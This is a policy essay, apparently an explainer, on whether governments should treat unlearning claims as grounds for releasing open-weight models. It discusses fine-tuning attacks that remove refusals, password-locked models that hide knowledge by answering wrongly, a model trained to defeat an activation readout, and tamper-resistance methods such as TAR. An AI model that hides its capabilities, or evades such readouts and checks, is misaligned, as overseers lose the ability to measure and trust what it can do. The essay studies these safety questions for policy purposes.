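# Should governments accept unlearning claims as grounds for releasing open-weight AI models?

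## Open weights and the argument from capability removal

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish such models, as do Meta and OpenAI in the United States. Some developers argue that a model is safe to publish because they kept a particular dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, out of it during training or removed it afterwards. Governments have to decide how far to rely on this argument.

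Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The model's parameters, called weights, are numbers that give the strength of these connections. A training program sets them by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to make the errors smaller. The model's abilities depend on the resulting file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

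Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes the most computing. The developer runs an enormous body of text, and often images and audio, through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Models pick up most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such knowledge is hard to remove.

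Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology images, or a ministry might fine-tune one on a language that few websites use. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it for any purpose.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. The model will then turn down a question about nerve agents, but it still has whatever chemistry it learned in pretraining. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the AI company Reflection, Proud and Fram (2026) point out that when the weights are published, an attacker can remove the refusals with a small amount of further training, because the capability remains in the parameters.

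### What publication changes

Most people use an AI model by sending requests to the developer's computers, without ever having a copy of the model. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, block requests with filtering software and close accounts. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. The filters are separate programs, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out.

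People want open weights for good reasons. A clinic can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to another company. Researchers can study the inside of a model, which a chat window does not allow, and small firms can build on a system they could not afford to train. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, whose own leading models are closed, but he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*). Most of the dispute is about the condition that the models lack dangerous capabilities.

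Some people use the same freedom for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tool for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Unlike with other risky product decisions, a developer cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main hosting site for such files. If that model had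 turned out to have a comparable fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version and asked people to use it. Hosting sites can delete a file, which deters casual users but does not remove copies on private disks.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It adds that the developer of an open model cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to a source. So a government that wrongly delays a release can correct the mistake next month, losing a month's benefits. If it wrongly approves one, it may not learn of the mistake for a long time, and could not undo the release then.

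Most open-weight releases are not fully open source, because the developer keeps the training data and training code private. If a developer says it left dangerous texts out of the training data, outsiders who download the weights cannot inspect the data to check.

### The argument for release

The question has become pressing because open models are catching up. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published an estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Developers of closed models can surround them with filters and monitoring, but a developer that plans to publish its weights has to change the model itself.

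A developer has two main options for keeping a dangerous capability out of an open-weight model. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge or a capability from a model that already has it. Either can support a removal claim, which is a developer's statement that a model no longer has, or never had, a named dangerous capability.

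Developers have sometimes cited the filtering of training data as a justification for publishing weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes how makers of open biology models such as Evo 2, which work on DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text, rely on leaving out data on dangerous pathogens. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced a study of filtered language models, co-author Stephen Casper made an especially strong removal claim. He said that filtering left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even when someone tried to train it further.

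Claims based on unlearning have weaker support. Proud and Fram tested a range of existing unlearning methods and concluded that unlearning is not currently enough on its own to make the safety case for an open-weight model. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and models far smaller than the leading ones, so their result may not hold for every model. But it comes from inside the industry and dates from November 2026.

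In a hypothetical case, a company named Larkfield has trained a general-purpose language model, Larkfield-2. The company's own tests show that the model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, so Larkfield puts it through unlearning. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, with four options per question, then drops from 71 percent to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. Its score on ordinary biology drops from 82 percent to 79 percent. Larkfield's engineers spend two weeks trying to bring the capability back by fine-tuning and never get the hazardous biology score above 31 percent. The company concludes that it has removed the capability and asks the national AI authority to accept this as grounds for publishing the weights next month. It encloses a summary of its tests, but nobody outside Larkfield has examined the model.

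Larkfield has gone rather quickly from a test score to a public decision. Written out in full, its argument has five premises:

1. The developer has removed the capability and not merely hidden it.
2. People who hold the weights cannot restore the capability at a cost they would pay.
3. Tests before release can show this.
4. Someone other than the developer can confirm it.
5. The benefits of release outweigh the risk that remains.

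If all five hold, the authority has good reason to accept the claim.

Even if nobody can afford to restore the capability using known methods, the first premise matters because other methods remain untried. Larkfield's engineers tested only a few. If the knowledge is gone, there is some reason to expect cheap methods in general to fail. If it is only suppressed, the next method someone tries might restore the capability in an afternoon.

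Even if a capability has really been removed, restoring it may not be hard, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model on material it never learned. As Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing could train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights makes recovery impossible. A government therefore cannot sensibly require that recovery be impossible, but it can ask how much data, computing, skill and time recovery would take.

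Restoring a removed capability has to be hard for the most capable person who would want to do it and share the result, not just for the average user. Tse and colleagues observe that once one person has made a harmful version of a model, that person can pass it on to others, who don't have to repeat the work. However, they also note that the largest models need so much computing and expertise to run and fine-tune that only well-resourced groups are likely to misuse them. Two weeks of work by Larkfield's own engineers is therefore informative only if serious attackers would not put in much more effort.

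The premise about testing is hard to establish because it requires proving a negative. A developer can show that a stated amount of effort failed to restore a capability, but this does not show that nobody will restore it. Some developers have at least tried to test the right thing, the model as an attacker might alter it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 alongside gpt-oss, describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its own "High" level of biological risk.

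OpenAI ran that test on its own model, under its own risk framework. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, and that the public "can only take their word for it". This is why the argument has a premise about outside confirmation, separate from the one about testing: a developer might have excellent evidence that no outsider can examine. Some developers do bring outsiders in. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, gave four organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling, one of them to probe for dangerous capabilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity. The company chose those organisations itself, and a government would want to know the terms on which they worked.

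The last premise is a value judgement that laboratory results can't settle. It weighs the benefits of openness against the remaining risk beyond what existing models already pose. It should also account for what the model loses through unlearning. Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work as well as harm, and unlearning tends to damage related skills. Larkfield-2, for example, lost three points on ordinary biology. If vaccine researchers needed what it lost, the release is worth less than the company supposes.

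The argument needs all five premises to hold, so modest doubts about each can make it more likely than not that at least one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the authority is 80 percent confident in the first premise, and 80 percent confident in each later one assuming the earlier ones hold. Its confidence that all five hold should then be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

Even if a removal claim fails, a developer may have another argument for release, that its model was never capable enough to matter. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) defends the release of Inkling on the ground that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. OpenAI made the same kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with o3 and other models. The Thinking Machines document describes the removal of dangerous capabilities as "an active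 research question rather than an established solution". An authority should assess this argument from low capability separately from removal claims, since evidence that a model is weak does not show whether removal works on a strong one.

### What "grounds for release" could mean in law

Larkfield asks the authority to accept its claim as grounds for release. In most countries an official might fairly reply that the company needs no grounds, because most governments do not require permission to publish weights. In August 2026 the White House set out a plan for testing advanced models before release, but the review is voluntary and excludes American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that an exempt model might still face review later if its capabilities jump (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*,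 2026).

A removal claim could still have legal effect in several ways, and the consequences of a false claim would differ considerably among them.

The mildest option is public purchasing. A health ministry, for example, could buy services only from suppliers whose claims of capability removal in their open models have been confirmed. Larkfield would then have a commercial reason to get its claim confirmed, but it could still publish the weights without confirmation.

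A law could instead require developers to file a risk report that includes the removal claim. The authority might do no more than receive the report. Filing the claim would still have some value, because it would commit Larkfield to a definite statement that any researcher could test once the weights were released. By then, the results could only inform the next release.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do damage. A legislature could partly settle this by protecting developers from liability if they had removed the relevant capability to a stated standard. A court would then examine Larkfield's two weeks of testing in hindsight, and the victims would bear the loss if the standard had been too low.

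An exemption based on the claim would release Larkfield from duties that otherwise apply to capable models, such as outside testing or incident reporting. Using the claim this way is riskier than it looks, because those duties may be the ones that would have exposed a false claim. A commentary in Tech Policy Press opposes any exemption from risk-reduction requirements for open models, but also calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea".

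Only a licence condition would make release depend on the unlearning claim, because Larkfield could not lawfully publish the weights until the authority had accepted its evidence. Governments know how to impose such conditions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time and switched both models off worldwide. A developer cannot switch off weights it has already published, so a licence for open weights has to come before release to have any effect.

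The authority would also need criteria for its decisions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, calls for "concrete, testable safety criteria" for release decisions. DeepSeek recently set its own criteria in a policy of 3 December 2026, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Under the policy, approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights. Before any open-weight release, the company will test the model with its external safeguards switched off. If the model matches the leading closed systems in any of four risk areas, one of which is chemical and biological hazards, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after an analysis documents a margin of safety below critical thresholds. However, the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish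 the full analysis.

A company may run its own release review on those terms. A public authority would have more trouble rejecting Larkfield for unpublished reasons, especially in the United States, where a refusal might restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way.

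## What it means to say that a capability has been removed

Before the authority can set criteria for a claim like Larkfield's, it has to know what the company is claiming. "We removed the capability" could mean at least four things:

1. The behavioural claim: the model does not show the capability when someone asks for it.
2. The internal claim: no reading of the model's internal states reveals the knowledge.
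3. The cost claim: restoring the capability costs at least a stated amount.
4. The never-learned claim: restoring the capability costs about as much as teaching it to a similar model that never had it.

Each claim on the list implies more than the one before it about what is left in the weights. Larkfield has evidence for the behavioural claim, since its model now does little better than guessing on hazardous biology. The engineers' two weeks of fine-tuning are some evidence for a cost claim, although the company has not named an amount. Larkfield has no evidence for the internal claim or the never-learned claim. Yet most people would take "removed" to mean that the model is now like one that never learned the material.

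### How one claim can hold while the next fails

Larkfield-2 might score 26 percent because unlearning taught it to give wrong answers to questions it could still answer correctly. Researchers deliberately build models like this to test detection methods, such as password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) looked for hidden answers in such models by reading their activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text. On multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, Dingeto averages the difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones, which gives a direction. For a new question, the method picks the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction.

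On a password-locked model that was giving wrong answers, the method picked the right option 93 percent of the time. On questions the models really could not answer, it scored only about 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected by chance with four options. So the behavioural claim can be true of a model even when anyone who examines its internals can read off the answers.

After unlearning, by contrast, the method's accuracy on a version of Google's Gemma 2 model fell from 85 percent to 39 percent, close to the 35 percent it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer. By this reading the knowledge is gone, but Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. Larkfield-2 could likewise pass an internal reading and then answer the hazardous questions again after a few hours of fine-tuning. The internal claim would have looked true even though any useful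 cost claim would be false.

The internal claim is also hard to establish, because it covers every possible way of reading the model's internals, and an examiner can try only the ways that exist. Dingeto trained one model specifically to defeat the readout method. The readout fell to the level seen for questions the model can't answer, although the model kept its capability.

Suppose that restoring Larkfield-2's capability takes $200,000 of computing and expert labour. Suppose Larkfield has also trained an otherwise identical model without the hazardous biology data, and that teaching it this material costs $2 million. A claim that recovery costs at least $150,000 is then true, but the never-learned claim is false, because something left in Larkfield-2's weights makes the material ten times cheaper to learn.

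Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can appear to have lost a capability while its weights still make that capability easier to relearn. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, and the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights.

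Lee and colleagues could also adjust how quickly an unlearned model relearned what had been removed. They damaged the model's weights with random noise, then trained it to behave as it had before the damage. Adding more noise meant that the repair took more computing and that later relearning was slower. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 percent as much computing to produce. The models were small and the tasks simple, but the results suggest that developers can make a capability harder to recover by using more computing to remove it.

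The never-learned claim can be true of a dangerous model. If teaching the capability to the twin costs only $5,000, restoring it to Larkfield-2 might also cost $5,000, and the removal would be complete but nearly useless. Larkfield needs the never-learned claim to support its first premise, that it removed the capability rather than merely hiding it. To support its second premise, that nobody would pay to restore the capability, it needs a cost claim with a high enough figure. An authority concerned about misuse should give that figure more weight than the never-learned claim.

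A developer also cannot assume that a result in one domain will hold in another. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compared unlearned models with models retrained without the unwanted images. The unlearned models recovered a forgotten class of handwritten digits less readily than the retrained model did, but every unlearned model recovered a forgotten attribute of celebrity faces more readily.

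### Refusals, filters and deleted records

Developers and researchers use the word "unlearning" for several things other than removing a capability. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal processing of a topic, overwriting facts with other facts, and filtering what users see, none of which they would call machine unlearning.

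Refusal training supports at most the behavioural claim, and only when people ask in the expected way. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares versions of a model that give similarly safe responses and finds that hazardous concepts are more accessible inside some versions than others. For an open-weight model, a filter does not support even the behavioural claim, because users can run the model without it.

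Deleting personal or copyrighted data is a different problem, and an older one. It also has an exact definition. Let *D* be the training data and *S* the part to delete. The ideal result is a model trained from scratch on *D* without *S*. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set *R* of possible models,

Pr[unlearning gives a model in *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retraining gives a model in *R*] + δ,

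and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the finished model which procedure produced it. Larger values allow more difference.

A model can meet this standard perfectly and still be able to answer every question about the deleted material. If a hospital withdraws its measles records, the model can still describe measles, because thousands of other documents do. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling this kind of deletion "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, starting from some examples of it. An unlearned model is then compared with one trained without any examples of the behaviour, including those the developer had not identified.

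Larkfield needs unlearning in this sense, but the exact definition is of limited help here. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify the full set of examples. The never-learned claim therefore compares Larkfield-2 with a model that Larkfield can only approximate. The company could train a smaller version on filtered data, or use an earlier version from before the model was trained on most of the hazardous material, but it would have to say which it chose and why.

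How much removal is enough depends on the harm. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, consider it sufficient for copyright that the model stops reproducing the text. For personal data, they want the traces inside the model weakened too. For hazardous knowledge, they want the model to be equivalent to one retrained without it, and they find that none of the methods they reviewed achieves this. That standard is arguably too strict for a release decision, where it matters more how hard the knowledge is to recover.

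### Why removing data does not control what a model can do

The best-known case against relying on unlearning is *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). They argue that people confuse removing the effect of particular training data from a model's weights with suppressing particular content in its outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

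The password-locked models show that suppression leaves information in the weights, where it can still affect what the model produces. Less obviously, removing information does not always stop a model from producing the content it was meant to prevent. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some from Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

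Bogen and colleagues accept that a developer could remove a few specific pieces of dangerous knowledge, such as data on the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But a person can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and a model without that knowledge would be useless for much else. They add that users can supply missing information themselves. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule might need only an explanation of the parts they don't understand, and a model that has unlearned the recipe may still be able to explain those parts.

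They conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X".

Much of this argument is about guarantees, which a government cannot sensibly require. The point about users supplying information is harder for Larkfield to answer. Its engineers measured how hard it is to put the knowledge back into the weights, but a user with a relevant document can paste it into the prompt instead. Larkfield also cannot rely on a filter to stop such a user.

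### Rebuilding a capability from harmless parts

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from capabilities in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Knowledge, such as a particular fact, is usually localised in a model's weights, while a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, and is spread more widely. They argue that a model might therefore rebuild a lost capability from what remains, even after a list of dangerous facts has been deleted. For instance, it might work out how to exploit a security flaw from basic programming concepts.

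Barez and colleagues also object that dual-use knowledge is dangerous or useful depending on who has it. Detailed information about software vulnerabilities helps attackers, but security professionals need it too. Removing it could even make the model less safe, because the model may then fail to notice and avoid vulnerabilities in new settings. They think unlearning is most viable for privacy, where the target is a set of identifiable records.

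Their paper surveys open problems and does not measure how often models rebuild capabilities. That probably depends on how well the model reasons. Lee and colleagues also ran their experiment with arithmetic, using a small model that had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division. Multiplication is repeated addition, yet this model learned the missing operations much more slowly than one that had previously learned them. A model that can reason at length might work out multiplication without any examples. If so, experiments on small models make removal look more durable than it would be in a leading model.

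There is better evidence that unlearning damages legitimate uses. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmless and hazardous requests in these fields use the same technical vocabulary, so the model processes them similarly in its early and middle layers and differently mainly in the deeper ones. Existing techniques for limiting the damage protect general abilities such as trivia and common coding, but not harmless work close to the hazardous topic. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests the idea more directly by varying how much the model's representations overlap while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed. More overlap made the damage worse, although changing the training to vary the overlap may have altered other properties of the model.

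An average score can hide such damage. Larkfield-2 lost only three points on ordinary biology. Suppose the test had 1,000 questions, 50 of them on virology, and the model used to get 41 of those 50 right. If the 30 correct answers it lost were all on virology, it now gets 11 of the 50 right and would be of little use to a vaccine laboratory.

### Virology and software security

General virology covers how viruses enter cells, how they multiply and how the immune system responds. A developer could define its removal clearly enough as the model doing no better on textbook questions than a model trained without the textbooks. But hardly anyone would want a model without this knowledge, since doctors and vaccine researchers use it all the time.

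The authority is worried more narrowly about practical help with making and spreading a dangerous pathogen. Some of the knowledge involved is specialised and concerns only a few agents, and the rest is ordinary laboratory skill. A removal claim can be well defined for the specialised part if someone writes down what that part includes. Yoon and colleagues point out that this boundary is a policy choice, since a developer asked to remove help with bomb-making has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry too. If Larkfield sets the boundary itself, it can set it narrowly enough to make the claim easy to satisfy.

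In software security, it is difficult to separate offensive capabilities from defensive ones at all. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI, pairs developing malware with developing security tools, for example, and gathering intelligence on a target with monitoring threats to one's own systems. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the person then repairs it or exploits it. A developer could remove detailed knowledge of particular attacks, but a claim to have removed "offensive cyber capability" while keeping the defensive kind has no clear meaning.

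The tests have the same trouble. Researchers often score unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions meant to stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read a sample of 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. Their model originally answered 58 percent of the cybersecurity questions correctly. If it lost only the dangerous knowledge, it should guess on 108 questions and do as well as before on the other 20, which gives

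(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

The ideal score is therefore about 30 percent. A developer that proudly reports 25 has probably removed some ordinary computing knowledge too.

Harmless knowledge seems to be easier to preserve in biology than in cybersecurity. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous passages in training text instead of erasing the knowledge. For biology, general encyclopedia articles were enough to preserve the model's harmless knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add harmless security texts, because these are closer to the hazardous material and the model would otherwise refuse too many requests.

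Even so, the two fields are not fully separate inside a model. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, the accuracy of the internal reading also fell from 91 to 68 percent in biology and from 76 to 51 percent in chemistry. Both subjects are still readable, as Dingeto says, but these are large drops for subjects the unlearning did not target. The result comes from a single run.

A removal claim is well defined when someone can write one list of tasks the model should fail and another of tasks it should still do, with no task on both lists. That looks feasible for specialised knowledge about named pathogens, but much less so for general laboratory skill and most of software security.

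### Can specialised knowledge be separated?

Defenders of removal can accept most of what Barez and colleagues say about general skills and still argue that some capabilities also depend on rare knowledge. A skilled baker who has never seen a rival's recipe may need months of trials to reproduce it. Similarly, a model with excellent general biology might be unable to work out details that took years of laboratory work to discover. In that case, removing those details would disable the dangerous capability and leave ordinary biology mostly intact.

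*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) gives this reply some support. It presents a method that locates the parts of a model that carry a capability, then changes them while interfering as little as possible with other functions. The method removes capabilities more selectively than methods that alter weights broadly, and it consistently slows recovery, though sufficiently strong fine-tuning can still restore part of the capability. Of the four claims, this strengthens the one about the effort recovery takes, but it does not establish the never-learned claim.

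If dangerous knowledge can be removed separately from general knowledge, whether that helps the authority depends on what would-be attackers lack. Removing rare technical details could stop attackers who lack them, at least until they find the details elsewhere and paste them into the prompt. If attackers mainly need help understanding ordinary techniques and working out why an experiment failed, the model can still provide that help, so the knowledge that is easiest to remove cleanly may not be the knowledge that matters most.

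Larkfield could still make a claim worth examining, but it would have to stop saying "we removed the capability". *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that claims match the demonstrated results and state trade-offs and limits separately for each setting. Larkfield would then have to name the categories of knowledge it targeted, describe the easiest recovery method its engineers found, report how the model performs when the user supplies the missing documents, and give virology scores separately from those for the rest of biology.

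## Unlearning after training and how well it lasts

Larkfield applied unlearning to a finished model. The usual methods need two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, such as research papers on dangerous pathogens. The retain set holds ordinary text that represents everything the model should keep. The developer then fine-tunes the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired result. The loss has one part that falls as the model gets worse on the forget set and another that rises if the model changes on the retain set.

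The simplest methods make the model assign a low probability to the text in the forget set. Another family disrupts the model's internal activations rather than targeting its output. The best known of these is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), introduced in 2024. Researchers still compare new methods against it, as in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

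### How RMU works

RMU comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that also introduced the WMDP test. A developer who uses it goes through these steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one layer to work on.
2. Draw a random direction in the space of that layer's activations, and keep it fixed from then on.
3. Run passages from the forget set through the model and measure how far their activations are from a distant point in the random direction.
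4. Run passages from the retain set through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart the two sets of activations are.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink both distances, and repeat with new passages.

*unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes out the two parts of the loss. Together they give

*L* = mean over *F* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α* × mean over *R* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

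*F* is the forget set, *R* is the retain set and *x* is a passage from one of them. *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for that passage at the chosen layer of the model in training, and *h*₀(*x*) is the same list for the frozen copy. *u* is the random direction, a list of numbers scaled to have length 1, and the positive number *c* sets how far along that direction the target lies. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. *α* is the weight given to preserving the rest of the model relative to disrupting the topic.

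Suppose a layer had only two activations. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A passage about a pathogen gives (3, 1) in the original model, and its squared distance from the target is 9 + 49 = 58. Training might move the activations to (5.5, 7.5), which reduces the squared distance to 0.5. It might also shift the activations for a passage about gardening from (2, 4) to (2.1, 3.8), a squared distance of 0.05. If *α* is 100, that small shift adds 5 to the loss, so further training would push strongly to reverse it.

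Real layers have thousands of activations, but the effect is the same. The random direction is unrelated to pathogens, so the later layers receive something close to noise when the text is about pathogens. When it is about gardening, their input is almost exactly the same as before.

In the first version of their paper, Li, Pan and colleagues called the method CUT and used a more meaningful target. They compared the model's activations for a prompt saying "You are a novice" at some topic with those for "You are an expert", and pushed the model towards the novice. The later version replaced that target with the random direction, so RMU garbles the topic rather than turning the model into a beginner.

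Much of the knowledge may survive this. In the first version, Li, Pan and colleagues found it enough to update the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and made the method practical on a model with 34 billion weights. All the other layers keep their old weights, so whatever they contributed to answering questions about pathogens is still there and could be used again if they received a sensible input. The LessWrong post's title calls the change "mostly shallow".

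Later work has mostly tried to make the disruption stronger or more precise. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) presents a variant that adjusts *c* to the size of the original activations, because a fixed *c* works poorly at some layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods like RMU disturb features of the activations indiscriminately, and proposes a more selective version. These changes improve how the model behaves at release but do not by themselves make the unlearning harder to reverse.

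### What WMDP measures, and how RMU scored

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses proxies for weapons knowledge because a public test of the real knowledge would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. They removed anything they judged sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668.

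Li, Pan and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge needed for misuse. They caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine such knowledge into the steps of making a weapon.

The researchers also checked whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. While writing the test, they had set aside 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the method did not merely lower scores on the published questions.

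The first version of the paper reports these scores for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, and for the larger Yi-34B. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
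| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

These scores are for the "novice" version. For RMU with its random direction, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* reports 28.8 percent on both hazardous subjects and 56.8 percent on MMLU, also with Zephyr-7B. Changing the target made little difference.

Guessing raises a model's score, so the raw scores understate the change. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). A score of 65.5 percent means it knows about 54 percent of the answers, and a score of 28.8 percent means about 5 percent. By this measure, RMU reduced the knowledge the model could show by about nine tenths.

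Two further tests seemed to confirm that the knowledge was gone. Li, Pan and colleagues trained simple readout programs on the unlearned model's activations, which did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but was still producing gibberish on the unlearned one after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a high-end chip. The search was tested on only one question from each of two subjects.

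Unlearning also removed useful knowledge. Zephyr-7B's MMLU average fell by only 1.5 points, and the model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li, Pan and colleagues did not attempt unlearning for chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit was worth the damage.

Li, Pan and colleagues proposed unlearning for closed models, where the company could apply it before serving the model to the public and keep an unrestricted version for approved virologists and security professionals. In their question-and-answer tests, they assumed a user who sees only the model's output. They also noted that removal is weak under open access, because users could put filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning. A developer that cites RMU's scores as grounds for an open release is using them for a purpose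 they were not designed for.

### TAR, or rehearsing the attack

In this literature, tampering means deliberately changing a model's weights to remove a safeguard. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on WMDP, tried to build a safeguard that would survive tampering. They accepted that fine-tuning easily undoes ordinary unlearning, and their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), includes fine-tuning attacks in training.

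The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, then runs many rounds of training, 750 in the main experiments. In each round, the program simulates several short fine-tuning attacks on the current model and checks how the attacked versions handle the hazardous material. It then adjusts the weights of the pre-attack model so that the same attacks would work less well next time. A second term in the loss, similar to the one in RMU, preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

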